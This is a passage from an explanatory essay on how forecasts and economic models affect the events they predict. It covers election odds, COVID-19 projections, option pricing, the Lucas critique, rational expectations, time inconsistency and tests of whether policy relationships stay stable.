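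These experiments don't directly contradict the game, because vote shares had no detectable effect there either, and nobody knows how many people read the postcards. Voters may also react more when the result is almost certain. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls had been released and the outcome was largely clear. But Gerber and colleagues caution that parties and other political elites may also respond to polls, which makes the voters' own reaction hard to isolate.

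Win probabilities probably have a much smaller effect on real turnout than they had in the game. A small effect could still have changed the result in 2016, because Clinton lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. About 2 percent more Clinton voters in those states would have been enough, and an effect of that size is difficult to detect even in a large experiment.

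### Epidemic projections

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals responded. The same day, the British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and a week later it told them to stay at home.

Here too the projection and the outcome shared causes, so the timing may exaggerate the projection's influence. Government advisers knew of the team's work before it came out. They also had new data suggesting that the virus had spread further than they had thought, and they could see what was happening in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. The projection very likely added to the pressure for stricter measures, but it is much harder to say how many days it brought them forward.

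People also changed their behavior without orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location data to compare neighboring areas of the United States with different restrictions. They found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percent and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Fear of the virus evidently had a large effect, but reported deaths or a sick neighbor could cause that fear as easily as a projection could.

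Alarming information about a disease may make people less cautious. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson and colleagues gave 3,610 people in the United States and Britain either high or low expert estimates of how infectious the virus was. The more infectious people believed it to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, apparently because they thought they would catch it anyway. The results come from a survey taken during an unusual few weeks, so they may not hold for other epidemics. If they do, a frightening forecast could partly fulfill itself by making people less careful.

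The Imperial figure was a forecast of what would happen if people didn't react. They did react, so the actual death toll can't show whether the forecast was right. Grading a warning that people heeded requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which has to come from another model.

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, collected forecasts from many teams every week and combined them. Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared these forecasts with reported deaths and found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Most forecasts looked only one to four weeks ahead. People who die of COVID-19 usually die weeks after infection, so most deaths in the two weeks after a forecast come from infections that had already happened when it was published.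 Accuracy over two weeks is therefore weak evidence that a model could predict what happens once people have had time to react. The hub's effect on policy is less well documented than Imperial's.

### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

Prices can react to a forecast within minutes. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, an error in how the website FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts briefly put Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60 percent. Westwood and colleagues report that betting-market odds of a Republican House rose above 50 percent and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Such an error helps researchers separate a forecast's effect from that of real conditions, although some traders may have misread the same early counts themselves.

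The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a much slower case in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. The formula is a theory rather than a forecast, but it does predict the prices traders will pay. Traders can look up every input except the share's volatility, meaning how much its price will fluctuate. An analyst can therefore test the formula by working backward from each option's market price to the volatility that would produce it. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same day should give the same volatility.

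When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, option prices did not fit the Black-Scholes formula well. Fischer Black then sold traders sheets of prices calculated from the formula, and they bought options priced below those values and sold options priced above them, which moved prices toward the formula. In MacKenzie's account, the fit became close and stayed close until October 19, 1987, when US share prices fell by more than 20 percent in one day. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have generally cost more than the formula implies.

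MacKenzie suggests that the theory may have contributed to its own failure. Many large investors had adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory that required them to sell as prices fell, and this selling may have made the crash worse. The traders' use of the price sheets is good evidence that the formula moved prices toward its predictions, though there was no comparable market without the formula. Trading also became cheaper in those years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic and would have improved the fit anyway. The claim that the theory contributed to its own failure is more speculative, because investors may simply have learned from the crash that shares can fall 20 percent in a day, which the formula treats as practically impossible.

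### When the effect is large

The IMF's forecasts seem to have the most influence where governments trust them and have few alternatives. In surveys cited by Beaudry and Willems, 88 percent of national authorities said they considered the IMF's projections the benchmark for judging economic prospects, and 75 percent called them valuable for making policy. The lack of an effect in advanced economies suggests that rival forecasters weaken this influence, but they can do so only if their forecasts differ from the IMF's. Private growth forecasts closely follow those of the IMF and governments and tend to be too optimistic in the same way, so a country may have far fewer independent forecasts than forecasters.

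For a forecast to move events, its audience must also be able to act on it. A finance minister can borrow against expected growth, and a trader can buy an underpriced option, but one voter has almost no power over an election. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have influenced events more through a few officials than through millions of voters. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. They also note that James Comey, then director of the FBI, was certain Clinton would win when he told Congress shortly before the election that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. Neither account shows that a less confident forecast would have changed the decision, and an experiment on voters could not have detected such an effect.

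## Why do patterns in past data break when policy relies on them?

The IMF's growth forecasts and the 2016 election odds could affect events because people saw them. The Lucas critique applies even if nobody outside the finance ministry sees the forecast, because people still adapt to the policy. Robert Lucas presented the critique at a conference in 1973 and published it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that the large statistical models governments used to compare policies were unsuited to that task, however well they forecast.

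### The Phillips curve

Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s thought a government could choose a point on this curve and stay there. Imagine a country where people have expected 2 percent inflation for years, and where past data suggest

$$U = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi - 2),$$

where $U$ is the unemployment rate and $\pi$ is inflation, both in percent. At 2 percent inflation, unemployment is 6 percent. A planner who wants less unemployment tries 6 percent inflation in the formula and gets 4 percent.

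The planner has mistaken the 2 in the formula for a constant, when it is really the inflation people expected. If $\pi^e$ stands for expected inflation, the true relationship is

$$U = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Lucas explained why only unexpected inflation would matter. A producer sees the price of its own product right away, but learns about prices in general only later. When its price rises, it can't tell whether customers want more of its product, which is a reason to expand, or whether all prices are rising, which isn't. It therefore treats part of the increase as good news and produces more. (Lucas's model is about output, but more output usually takes more workers.)

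The planner's policy works at first. Inflation of 6 percent surprises people, and unemployment falls to 4 percent. Once people expect 6 percent inflation, producers no longer mistake it for higher demand, and unemployment returns to 6 percent with inflation three times as high as before. Getting unemployment back down to 4 percent would take 10 percent inflation, and once people expected that, it would take 14 percent.

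Economists had tried to test whether the trade-off was permanent by adding past inflation to their equations. Lucas showed that this doesn't work either. Suppose that under the old policy, half of any departure from 2 percent inflation carried over into the next year, and people knew this. The equation that fits the data is then

$$U_t = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi_t - 2) + 0.25\,(\pi_{t-1} - 2).$$

With inflation at 6 percent every year, this gives 5 percent unemployment. The planner would conclude that half the gain is permanent, although none of it is. The figure of 0.25 depends on how long bursts of inflation lasted under the old policy, so it would change under a policy of constant 6 percent inflation.

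Even the slope of the curve depends on policy. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of a product's price relative to other prices, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the general price level around what people expected. In Lucas's model, producers attribute a share

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any surprise price increase to demand for their own product. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. If erratic policy triples $\sigma^2$, the share falls to one quarter, and the same surprise has only half its former effect on output. A government that often uses surprise inflation therefore makes it less effective.

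US inflation reached 12 percent in late 1974, and unemployment reached 9 percent the following year. The old curve did not allow for both at once, and this failure helped make Lucas's argument famous. It did not prove the argument, because oil prices had also jumped. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how Keynesian economists doubted that changed expectations were the main cause. One of them was Lawrence Klein, who had built some of the models Lucas attacked.

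### Why the parameters change

Lucas summarized the standard method of policy evaluation in one equation:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the current state of the economy, such as output and prices, and $x_t$ contains outside influences, including policies such as tax rates. The term $\varepsilon_t$ represents random shocks, such as a bad harvest. The parameters $\theta$ are fixed numbers, like the 0.5 in the Phillips curve. An economist chooses the form of $F$ and estimates $\theta$ from past data. To compare two tax policies, the economist runs the equation forward twice, changing the path of $x_t$ but keeping $\theta$ the same.

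This comparison is valid only if $\theta$ is the same under both policies. But $\theta$ contains people's decision rules, such as how much of an extra dollar a household spends or how many machines a company buys when taxes fall. A sensible decision rule depends on what people expect. A household that gets an extra $1,000 this year will spend more of it if it expects another $1,000 next year. People's expectations about taxes and prices depend in turn on how the government usually behaves. Keeping $\theta$ fixed therefore means assuming that people still expect the old policy after the government adopts a new one.

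Lucas proposed to describe the economy with two equations instead:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

The equation for $x_t$ is the policy rule. For example, $\lambda$ might measure how sharply a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, while $\eta_t$ covers its unsystematic departures from the rule. The term $\theta(\lambda)$ means that people's behavior depends on the rule. A new $\lambda$ changes both the path of policy and how people respond to it, and the standard method leaves out the change in their response.

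To evaluate a policy, an economist then has to estimate how $\theta$ varies with $\lambda$. Lucas thought this was feasible only for rules that people understand. If a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern gradually, and nobody can predict when or how their behavior will change. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". He said that economists have no scientific way to evaluate anything except rules, but that there was no theoretical argument that fixed rules produce better results than case-by-case judgment.

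Lucas worked out $\theta(\lambda)$ by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match the probabilities implied by the model that describes them. Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that the critique itself holds without this assumption, as long as people's decisions depend on their expectations and a change of policy eventually changes those expectations.

### Household spending and tax credits

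Lucas's consumption example uses Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed share of their "permanent income", roughly the steady income they expect over the long run. Economists can't observe what a household expects, so they estimate it from past income, giving recent years more weight. The estimate works well as long as incomes keep fluctuating as they did in the past.

Suppose a household spends 90 percent of its permanent income. In the past, about a third of any change in its income has lasted, so a model fitted to its behavior predicts that it will spend about $300 of an extra $1,000 in the first year. The government then announces that it will pay the household $1,000 every year from now on. The household's permanent income rises by the full $1,000, and its spending rises by $900. The model's prediction approaches $900 only after the payments have continued for several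 years.

If the government instead announces a single payment of $1,000, the model again predicts that the household will spend about $300. A household that knows the money won't come again would spread it over many years and, with a discount rate of about 5 percent, spend only about $45 in the first year. The prediction is far too high here and far too low in the earlier case because the model can't account for what the government announced. Lucas also showed that the error can last indefinitely, as it does when the payment grows by a fixed percentage each year.

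A policy change can make the old models wrong in the first quarter. Lucas gave the example of a tax increase that the government announces as temporary. Households know their income will recover, so they immediately spend a larger share of what is left. He used this example to counter some economists' hope that behavior would change slowly enough for the old models to work for a few quarters.

The third example is the investment tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of US tax changes by assuming companies regarded each change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession wants companies to see it as temporary, so they rush to buy equipment before it expires.

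The effect of a 10 percent credit on the cost of a $100 machine depends on how long the credit is expected to last. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14 percent a year and a depreciation rate of 15 percent. Without a credit, the company spends $114 on the machine, including the cost of capital, and the machine is worth $85 at the end of the year, so owning it for the year costs $29. A permanent credit lowers all these figures by a tenth, so the cost falls to $26.10. If the credit is certain to end next year, the company pays $90, or $102.60 with the cost of capital, but the machine will still be worth $85 because a new one will again cost the full $100. Owning it for the year then costs only $17.60.

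The chance of a future credit also gives companies a reason to delay buying machines, since a credit would reduce the value of the ones they already own. This possible loss raises the cost of owning a machine while no credit is in effect.

| What companies expect | Cost with credit off | Cost with credit on | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit very unlikely, but permanent once offered | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
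| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the fall in cost. In the middle case, which Lucas considered more realistic, switching on the credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method implies. In the extreme case, it has about 7 times the effect. These ratios assume that companies make all their adjustments within a year, and Lucas expected the 4.5 to be somewhat lower with more realistic delays. Lucas also could not say what the credit introduced in 1962 had achieved, because it was new and nobody knew how long companies had expected it to last.

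The standard method underestimates the policy's effect here, but overestimates it in the Phillips curve example. The critique therefore does not imply that government policy has no effect.

### Good forecasts and bad policy advice

The standard method uses the same equation to forecast and to compare policies, but good forecasts don't show that the policy comparisons are reliable. In the Phillips curve example, suppose inflation has varied between 1 and 3 percent for twenty years, and people have always expected 2 percent. The planner's equation, which fixes expected inflation at 2 percent, has then given the same predictions as the true equation, and both may have been right every year. They differ only once people expect something else. At 6 percent expected inflation, the planner's equation gives 4 percent unemployment and the true one gives 6. Another twenty years of similar data wouldn't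 help the planner choose between them.

Lucas praised the forecasting models of the time and expected them to improve. But the forecasters' own habits suggested to Lucas that the parameters were not fixed. They rarely used the figures available for 1929 to 1946, although with fixed parameters more data should always help. They often re-estimated their equations, and if an equation had been too high for several quarters, they simply shifted it down. Lucas compared this to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the parameters take a random step each period:

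$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \nu_{t+1}.$$

If a parameter moves in random steps of about 0.1 per quarter, it will typically be 0.1 from its starting value after one quarter and 1 after 25 years, because random steps add up in proportion to the square root of time. A forecaster who keeps updating the estimate can predict the next quarter well, but a simulation of a policy's long-run effects is almost worthless.

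Lucas went too far when he concluded that simulations with these models could "in principle, provide no useful information" about the effects of alternative policies. People may not notice a small policy change for a long time, so if a central bank that often moves interest rates by a quarter of a point does so once more than usual, past responses are probably still a good guide. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proposes a way to choose policies using past responses. It acknowledges that Lucas's critique limits the method, but cites earlier work by Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha to defend using it for modest changes. The tests reviewed in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) give conflicting results on how often real policy changes are large enough to make past responses unreliable.

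*Predictive economics* (2025) warns that the same gap between forecasting and policy evaluation exists in machine learning. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained several kinds of predictive model on data from simulated economies and then changed the policy rule. Xu measured errors on a scale where 1 is the normal variation in the data. In the simplest economy, the models' errors were below 0.1 under the old rule. When the government adopted a different spending rule, the errors rose to between 0.7 and 2.9, and the most flexible models did worst.

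In three other economies the errors stayed below 0.3. In one of these, the central bank began to react twice as strongly to inflation, which kept the economy within the range of conditions in the models' training data. This suggests that part of the failure in the simplest economy came from unfamiliar conditions rather than changed behavior, but the test doesn't separate the two. Training the models on data from many different spending rules reduced their errors in the simplest economy by a factor of roughly 9 to 33. Xu could generate such data because the economy was simulated. A real country has usually tried only a few policy rules, so to predict the effects of others, a forecaster needs a theory of how people would respond.

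### Earlier versions of the argument

Lucas wrote that most of his essay was implicit in the work of Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight. Friedman supplied the theory of consumption, and Lucas credited Knight and Muth with the underlying view of how people forecast policy. Lucas also said that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms. In 1953 Marschak wrote that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, and in a 1956 book Tinbergen discussed policies that change this structure. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, both thought such changes were uncommon, while Lucas thought any change of policy rule would cause them.

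The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, whom Lucas did not mention, had made a similar point in 1938. Frisch called a relationship "autonomous" if it would survive changes in the rest of the economy, and complained that Tinbergen's equations only described how economic quantities had moved together in the past. Frisch's colleague Trygve Haavelmo later illustrated the idea with a car. A driver can learn exactly how fast the car goes on a flat road at each accelerator position, but this knowledge becomes useless if a mechanic alters the engine.

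Frisch treated autonomy as a matter of degree. This is a more practical standard than Lucas's because an advisor can ask which relationships are likely to survive a particular policy change. The relationship between rainfall and harvests would survive almost any change in monetary policy, but the one between inflation and wage demands probably would not.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and confounding

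Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control, whatever the cause. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, partly as a joke, after seeing this happen at the Bank of England. Research there had found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. This encouraged the Bank to abolish direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and rely on interest rates instead. Banks then competed for deposits by offering higher interest, and within about two years the relationship broke down for the broad measure of money the Bank had chosen to watch, though it held for a narrower one. The Lucas critique is more specific, because it attributes the breakdown to changes in what people expect of policy.

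*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) is about people who manipulate the information a predictive model uses. Suppose an applicant can inflate one input by an amount $m$ at a cost of $m^2/2$, and each unit of that input raises the applicant's score by $b$. The applicant gains most by choosing $m = b$, which raises the score by $b^2$. Doubling $b$ therefore quadruples the error in the score, even if no one manipulated the data the model was trained on.

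Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it measures. For example, when US police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed. The Lucas critique doesn't require such corruption, since the Phillips curve breaks down even if every price and unemployment figure is reported honestly.

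Confounding occurs when a common cause, such as a severe outbreak, affects both the policy and the outcome. It can mislead an analyst even if nobody's expectations change. A randomized experiment removes confounding but not the problem Lucas described. Around 1970, researchers in New Jersey gave randomly chosen poor families a guaranteed income for three years and found that those with jobs did not work noticeably less. Critics pointed out that a sensible person would keep a job knowing the payments would stop after three years. The experiment was good evidence about a temporary guarantee, but people might well respond differently to a permanent one.

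## Does assuming rational expectations solve the problem?

To predict how people will behave under a new policy rule, an economist has to say how their expectations will change with it. Lucas did this by assuming rational expectations, which John Muth had proposed in 1961 to explain farm prices. Under this assumption, economists can calculate what people expect instead of guessing. This works well in small models, but it assumes that people know a great deal and makes it unclear what an advisor is for.

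### Muth's idea

Muth (1961) suggested in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Firms can still make mistakes and disagree, and they don't have to solve any equations. Muth claimed that their forecasts scatter around the theory's prediction instead of missing it in a consistent direction.

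Muth's main example is a crop that farmers plant before they know its price. Let $p$ be the price, measured from its normal level, $p^e$ the price farmers expected when they planted, and $u$ the effect of the weather on the harvest. Buyers demand $-\beta p$ and farmers supply $\gamma p^e + u$, also measured from normal levels. Setting demand equal to supply gives

$$p = -\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,p^e - \frac{u}{\beta}.$$

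This is a response function, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, which pushes the price down. Muth assumed that farmers expect the price the equation gives on average. The weather term averages zero, so $p^e = -(\gamma/\beta)\,p^e$, and the only solution is $p^e = 0$, the normal price. This is the self-consistent forecast of the 1954 papers, except that the farmers make it themselves.

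In the older "cobweb" theory, farmers expect last year's price to repeat. Suppose $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.8 and a bad harvest pushes the price $10 above normal. Farmers then plant too much, and the next price is $8 below normal, the one after that $6.40 above, and so on. So farmers expect a high price whenever a low one is coming. Muth pointed out that anyone who noticed this could profit from it, for example by selling better forecasts, until the pattern disappeared. The evidence also favored Muth, since firms' average forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation and hog price cycles were too long to fit the cobweb theory.

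Muth concluded that a public forecast has no substantial effect on the economy unless it contains inside information, because people already expect what the theory predicts. IMF forecasts provide some evidence against this claim. A mission chief's optimism is unrelated to a country's prospects, yet growth seems to respond to it. A sensible borrower could be misled if they can't tell whether a favorable forecast reflects the chief's optimism or the economy's prospects, but that borrower knows much less than the farmers in Muth's model.

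### One model under two policy rules

A small model from Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, shows how the assumption deals with a change of policy. The government sets the cost of studying engineering, $x_t$, in thousands of dollars. With invented numbers, and leaving out random influences, the number of students who enroll, in thousands, is

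$$y_t = 25 + 1.5\,E_t[x_{t+1}] - 2x_t,$$

where $E_t[x_{t+1}]$ is the cost students expect next year. A high cost this year puts students off, while a high expected cost next year encourages them to enroll now. The numbers 25, 1.5 and 2 are the structural parameters, which stay the same whatever the government does.

Now compare two policy rules, both with an average cost of $10,000. Under rule A, the government changes the cost at random for one year at a time, so students always expect $10,000 next year. Under rule B, 80 percent of any departure from $10,000 carries over into the next year, so students expect $10 + 0.8(x_t - 10)$. Substituting each expectation into the equation gives

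$$\text{Rule A: } y_t = 40 - 2x_t, \qquad \text{Rule B: } y_t = 28 - 0.8x_t.$$

A $1,000 cut attracts 2,000 extra students under rule A but only 800 under rule B. Under rule A, students hurry to enroll before the cut ends, whereas under rule B they expect most of it to last.

Suppose a government that has always followed rule A permanently cuts the cost to $5,000. A forecast based on its past data would be 10,000 extra students. But if students know that the cut is permanent, they expect $5,000 next year as well, and enrollment rises by only 2,500, from 20,000 to 22,500. An economist who assumes rational expectations predicts this correctly by keeping the three structural parameters and recalculating what students expect. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2025) quotes Lucas's description of the economist's task as writing a computer program that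 takes policy rules as input and produces economic statistics as output.

The economist still has to find the three parameters, but data from rule A reveal only the 40 and the 2. A model in which students ignore the future, with parameters 40, 0 and 2, fits those data just as well and predicts 10,000 extra students. Grossman notes that data like these can't reveal the effect of expectations unless theory links it to the other parameters. Data from both rules would reveal it. The slope shrinks by 1.2 when 80 percent of a change carries over, so the effect is 1.2 divided by 0.8, or 1.5. A government that has only ever followed rule A has to rely on theory.

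### The flood plain

People with rational expectations also foresee what the government will want to do later. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that this foresight can keep a government from achieving the best outcome, even if it knows exactly how its policies work and wants only the public good.

One of their examples is a flood plain, illustrated here with invented numbers. A hundred families are thinking of building houses there. Each would gain $50,000 from living on the plain if a dam protected it, but without a dam, floods would cost each family $200,000. The dam costs $10 million, twice what the families would gain in total. It is best if nobody builds, so the government announces that there will be no dam. But if the families build anyway, the government will spend $10 million on the dam to prevent $20 million of damage. The families know this, so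 they build. Society loses $5 million, even though the government made the best decision available once the houses were there.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if each decision is the best one given what has already happened, and given that the government will make its later decisions the same way. Such a policy ignores how later decisions affect what people do earlier. By the time the government decides about the dam, families have already chosen whether to build houses based on what they expected it to decide, so its decision can't change how many houses there are. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be most efficient, but a government that did so would get fewer inventions. Few people would recommend that, yet Kydland and Prescott thought economists were giving equivalent advice about inflation, where the result was more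 inflation and no less unemployment.

A law against building on the plain would solve the problem, but an announcement doesn't, because the government will have a good reason to break its word. A government can be tempted to abandon even a well-chosen rule. Kydland and Prescott found that the best rule depended on conditions at the start, so a government that recalculated it later would choose a different one. The rule therefore has to be hard to change, which also makes a mistaken rule hard to correct.

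An advisor who recommends the best action each time can therefore be right every time and still contribute to a bad result. If ministers ask whether to build the dam once the houses are there, the correct answer is yes. They needed to ask earlier what rule the government should follow for houses on flood plains. Lucas (1980), in *Rules, Discretion, and the Role of the Economic Advisor*, also recommended advising on rules, but on the grounds that economists can't evaluate anything else. When a conference asked what US economic policy should have been in 1974 and 1975, Lucas declined to answer, because the effects of any action would have depended on what people took it to mean for future policy, which nobody knew.

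Officials rarely get to choose a rule, however. Kocherlakota's *Practical Policy Evaluation* considers a policymaker who makes one of a long series of similar decisions, such as whether to move interest rates by a quarter of a point. Under fairly weak conditions, statistical analysis of past data can identify the best decision. But the method takes people's existing expectations about policy as given, so in the flood plain example it would recommend building the dam, and it can't show whether different expectations would be better.

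Updating the model after each policy change doesn't solve the problem either. Kydland and Prescott studied a government that estimates a model, chooses the best policy, and estimates the model again once people have adapted. In most of their examples, this process settled on the inferior "consistent" policy. In some, the process never settled, and attempts to stabilize the economy made it less stable.

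### Learning instead of knowing

Critics soon asked how people could come to have rational expectations. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) calls the literature "strangely vague" on this point. The usual answer is that people learn. Farmers, for example, can move their expectation part of the way toward each new price, like a forecaster who corrects errors in small steps. Their expectations can then reach the normal price, even in a market where expecting last year's price would make the price swings grow.

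*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general condition for such gradual learning to settle. A one-unit increase in the average expectation must raise the outcome by less than one unit. Crop markets meet this condition easily, because a higher expected price lowers the actual price. A bank may not meet it if its depositors react strongly to one another.

Learning also takes time. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) points out that the usual answer requires conditions to stay the same for long enough but does not specify how long. A new policy rule is itself a change in conditions. If the government moves from rule A to rule B, students will at first treat each cut as a one-year offer, and the slope will drift from $-2$ toward $-0.8$ as they learn. The rational-expectations model gives the final slope but not how many years it takes to get there.

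People can even settle permanently on a mistaken view, because they see only the results of what they do. A government that always builds the dam never finds out whether families would have stayed away if it had refused.

Moll objects that the necessary calculation is too hard. A household deciding on a mortgage needs a forecast of interest rates. In models where households differ in wealth, interest rates depend on how wealth is spread across the population, so a household with rational expectations has to forecast that distribution. Economists with powerful computers struggle to do this. Muth would reply that no household has to do the calculation as long as households' errors cancel out. But errors cancel only if people don't share them, and surveys suggest that people do share them. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (Cai, 2025) found that after an oil supply shock, professional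 forecasters tended to assume that income would stay at its current level.

*Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (Moll and Ryzhik, 2025) shows how to model an economy without assuming rational expectations. People start with a belief about future prices and make the best decisions they can given that belief. Their decisions determine today's prices, and they then revise the belief. This is much easier to compute because people have to forecast only a few prices. But beliefs can be wrong in many ways, and the economist has to choose one. Moll proposes choosing beliefs that are easy to compute, fit the survey evidence and respond to changes in policy. An economist who measures today's expectations in a survey and holds them fixed while simulating a new policy would repeat the mistake Lucas criticized.

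Cai tries to do better with a model in which people see their income rise or fall but can't tell whether the cause is lasting or temporary. They forecast with a simple rule that overlooks part of the way their own spending feeds back into income, but they choose the numbers in the rule to fit the economy they live in. A new policy changes those numbers but not the form of the rule, so the model answers the Lucas critique only in part, as Cai acknowledges. Cai compared a central bank that reacts promptly with one that reacts gradually, using two policies chosen to work equally well under rational expectations. When people used the simple rule, the gradual policy did worse because they mistook a slow response for a weak one.

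Other models of learning lead to different advice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* describes work by the economists Orphanides and Williams in which interest rates should change more gradually and react more strongly to inflation when people are learning. The choice of policy therefore depends on how people learn. But they also found that two simple rules chosen under rational expectations performed very well when people were learning, while the supposedly optimal policy reacted too weakly to inflation. This is a good reason for an advisor to test a rule under several assumptions about expectations and prefer one that does fairly well under all of them.

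### Shifting parameters and multiple equilibria

The structural parameters may also change with policy. In the engineering example, the 1.5 reflects how easily students can change the year they enroll. If the government often offers one-year discounts, universities may start to let students enroll early, which would raise the 1.5. An economist can model the universities' decision too, but that adds parameters that may also change. Preferences and technology are probably more stable than the spending habits in the older models, but economists need evidence to tell whether they are stable enough.

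There may also be more than one set of rational expectations, just as more than one forecast was correct for the bank whose depositors watched one another. On the flood plain, the government will build the dam only if there are more than 50 houses to protect, so families will stay away if they expect the others to, and build if they expect at least 50 others to build. The forecaster can't work out which to predict by assuming rational expectations. Assuming that people learn doesn't solve this either, because where they end up depends on what they believed at the start.

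Muth's claim that public forecasts have little effect fails in such cases. A widely believed forecast that the plain will fill with houses gives every family a reason to build, even if the forecaster has no inside information.

### The advisor inside the model

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon applied the Lucas critique to the method that Lucas and Thomas Sargent had developed in response to it. As Grossman explains, that method compares policy rules as if each would last forever. But a government that asks for advice on rules may change them, and people with rational expectations would take that possibility into account.

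Grossman therefore separates two questions: how the economy would behave if a different rule had always been in force, and what will happen if the government changes the rule now. In the engineering example, there would be 2,500 more students if the cost had always been $5,000 than if it had always been $10,000. But if earlier governments also promised permanent cuts, and each cut then shrank by 20% a year, students will expect the new cut to shrink too, as under rule B. An extra 4,000 students will then enroll in the first year, even if this government means to keep its promise.

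To be fully consistent, the economist would also have to model how governments choose their rules, including the advice they receive. Sargent and Neil Wallace wrote in 1976 that this "seems to rule out normative economics", or recommending policies, because the model would already determine what the government does. Sargent later used this as a reason to keep the inconsistent method. In *Rules versus Discretion* (1985), Barro was also pessimistic about the role of economists' policy advice.

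Grossman answers that an economist who predicts policy is a spectator, while an advisor is one of the players. A spectator may correctly predict that a chess champion will find the winning move, but the champion still has to find it. In Grossman's model, the government sets the cost of studying so that expected enrollment equals its target. A spectator who knows the target can forecast enrollment without knowing the cost, but the advisor has to work the cost out. To reach a target of 22,000 students, the government must set the cost at $9,000 if students expect it to return to $10,000 next year, and at $6,000 if they expect the new cost to be permanent.

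This answer preserves a role for advice, but the advisor must also consider what people expect it to recommend. If a government reliably follows its advisor, people who can predict the advice will react before the advisor gives it. An AI advisor could make this easy, because a property developer could ask the same system that ministers use whether it would recommend a dam once a hundred houses stood on the plain. If the answer is yes, the developer has good reason to start building, and each dam the system recommends encourages people to build on the next flood plain.

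## How much does the Lucas critique matter in practice?

Lucas showed that estimated relationships generally depend on the policy rule, but an advisor also needs to know how much they change when the rule does. If the change is small, past data remain a good guide. Economists still disagree about how large it is, and some institutions avoid choosing a side. Goutsmedt and colleagues mention that the French Treasury used two models, one open to the critique and one of the type developed in response to it.

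### Testing whether coefficients stay put

Suppose an economist estimates how an outcome $y_t$ depends on a policy variable $x_t$, and separately how the government sets policy:

$$y_t = a + b\,x_t + e_t, \qquad x_t = c + d\,z_t + v_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is whatever the government reacts to, such as last year's inflation, and $e_t$ and $v_t$ are random. Policy is "super exogenous" for $b$ if the first equation is enough to estimate $b$ and $b$ stays the same when the policy process changes. To test this, an economist finds a time when $c$ or $d$ shifted and checks whether $a$ or $b$ shifted too. In the engineering example, the relationship should fail the test, because the slope goes from $-2$ under rule A to $-0.8$ under rule B.

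A relationship that passes a test for invariance to policy changes has been checked only against changes that have already happened. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* quotes the economists who defined super exogeneity in 1983 as saying that invariance to all possible changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

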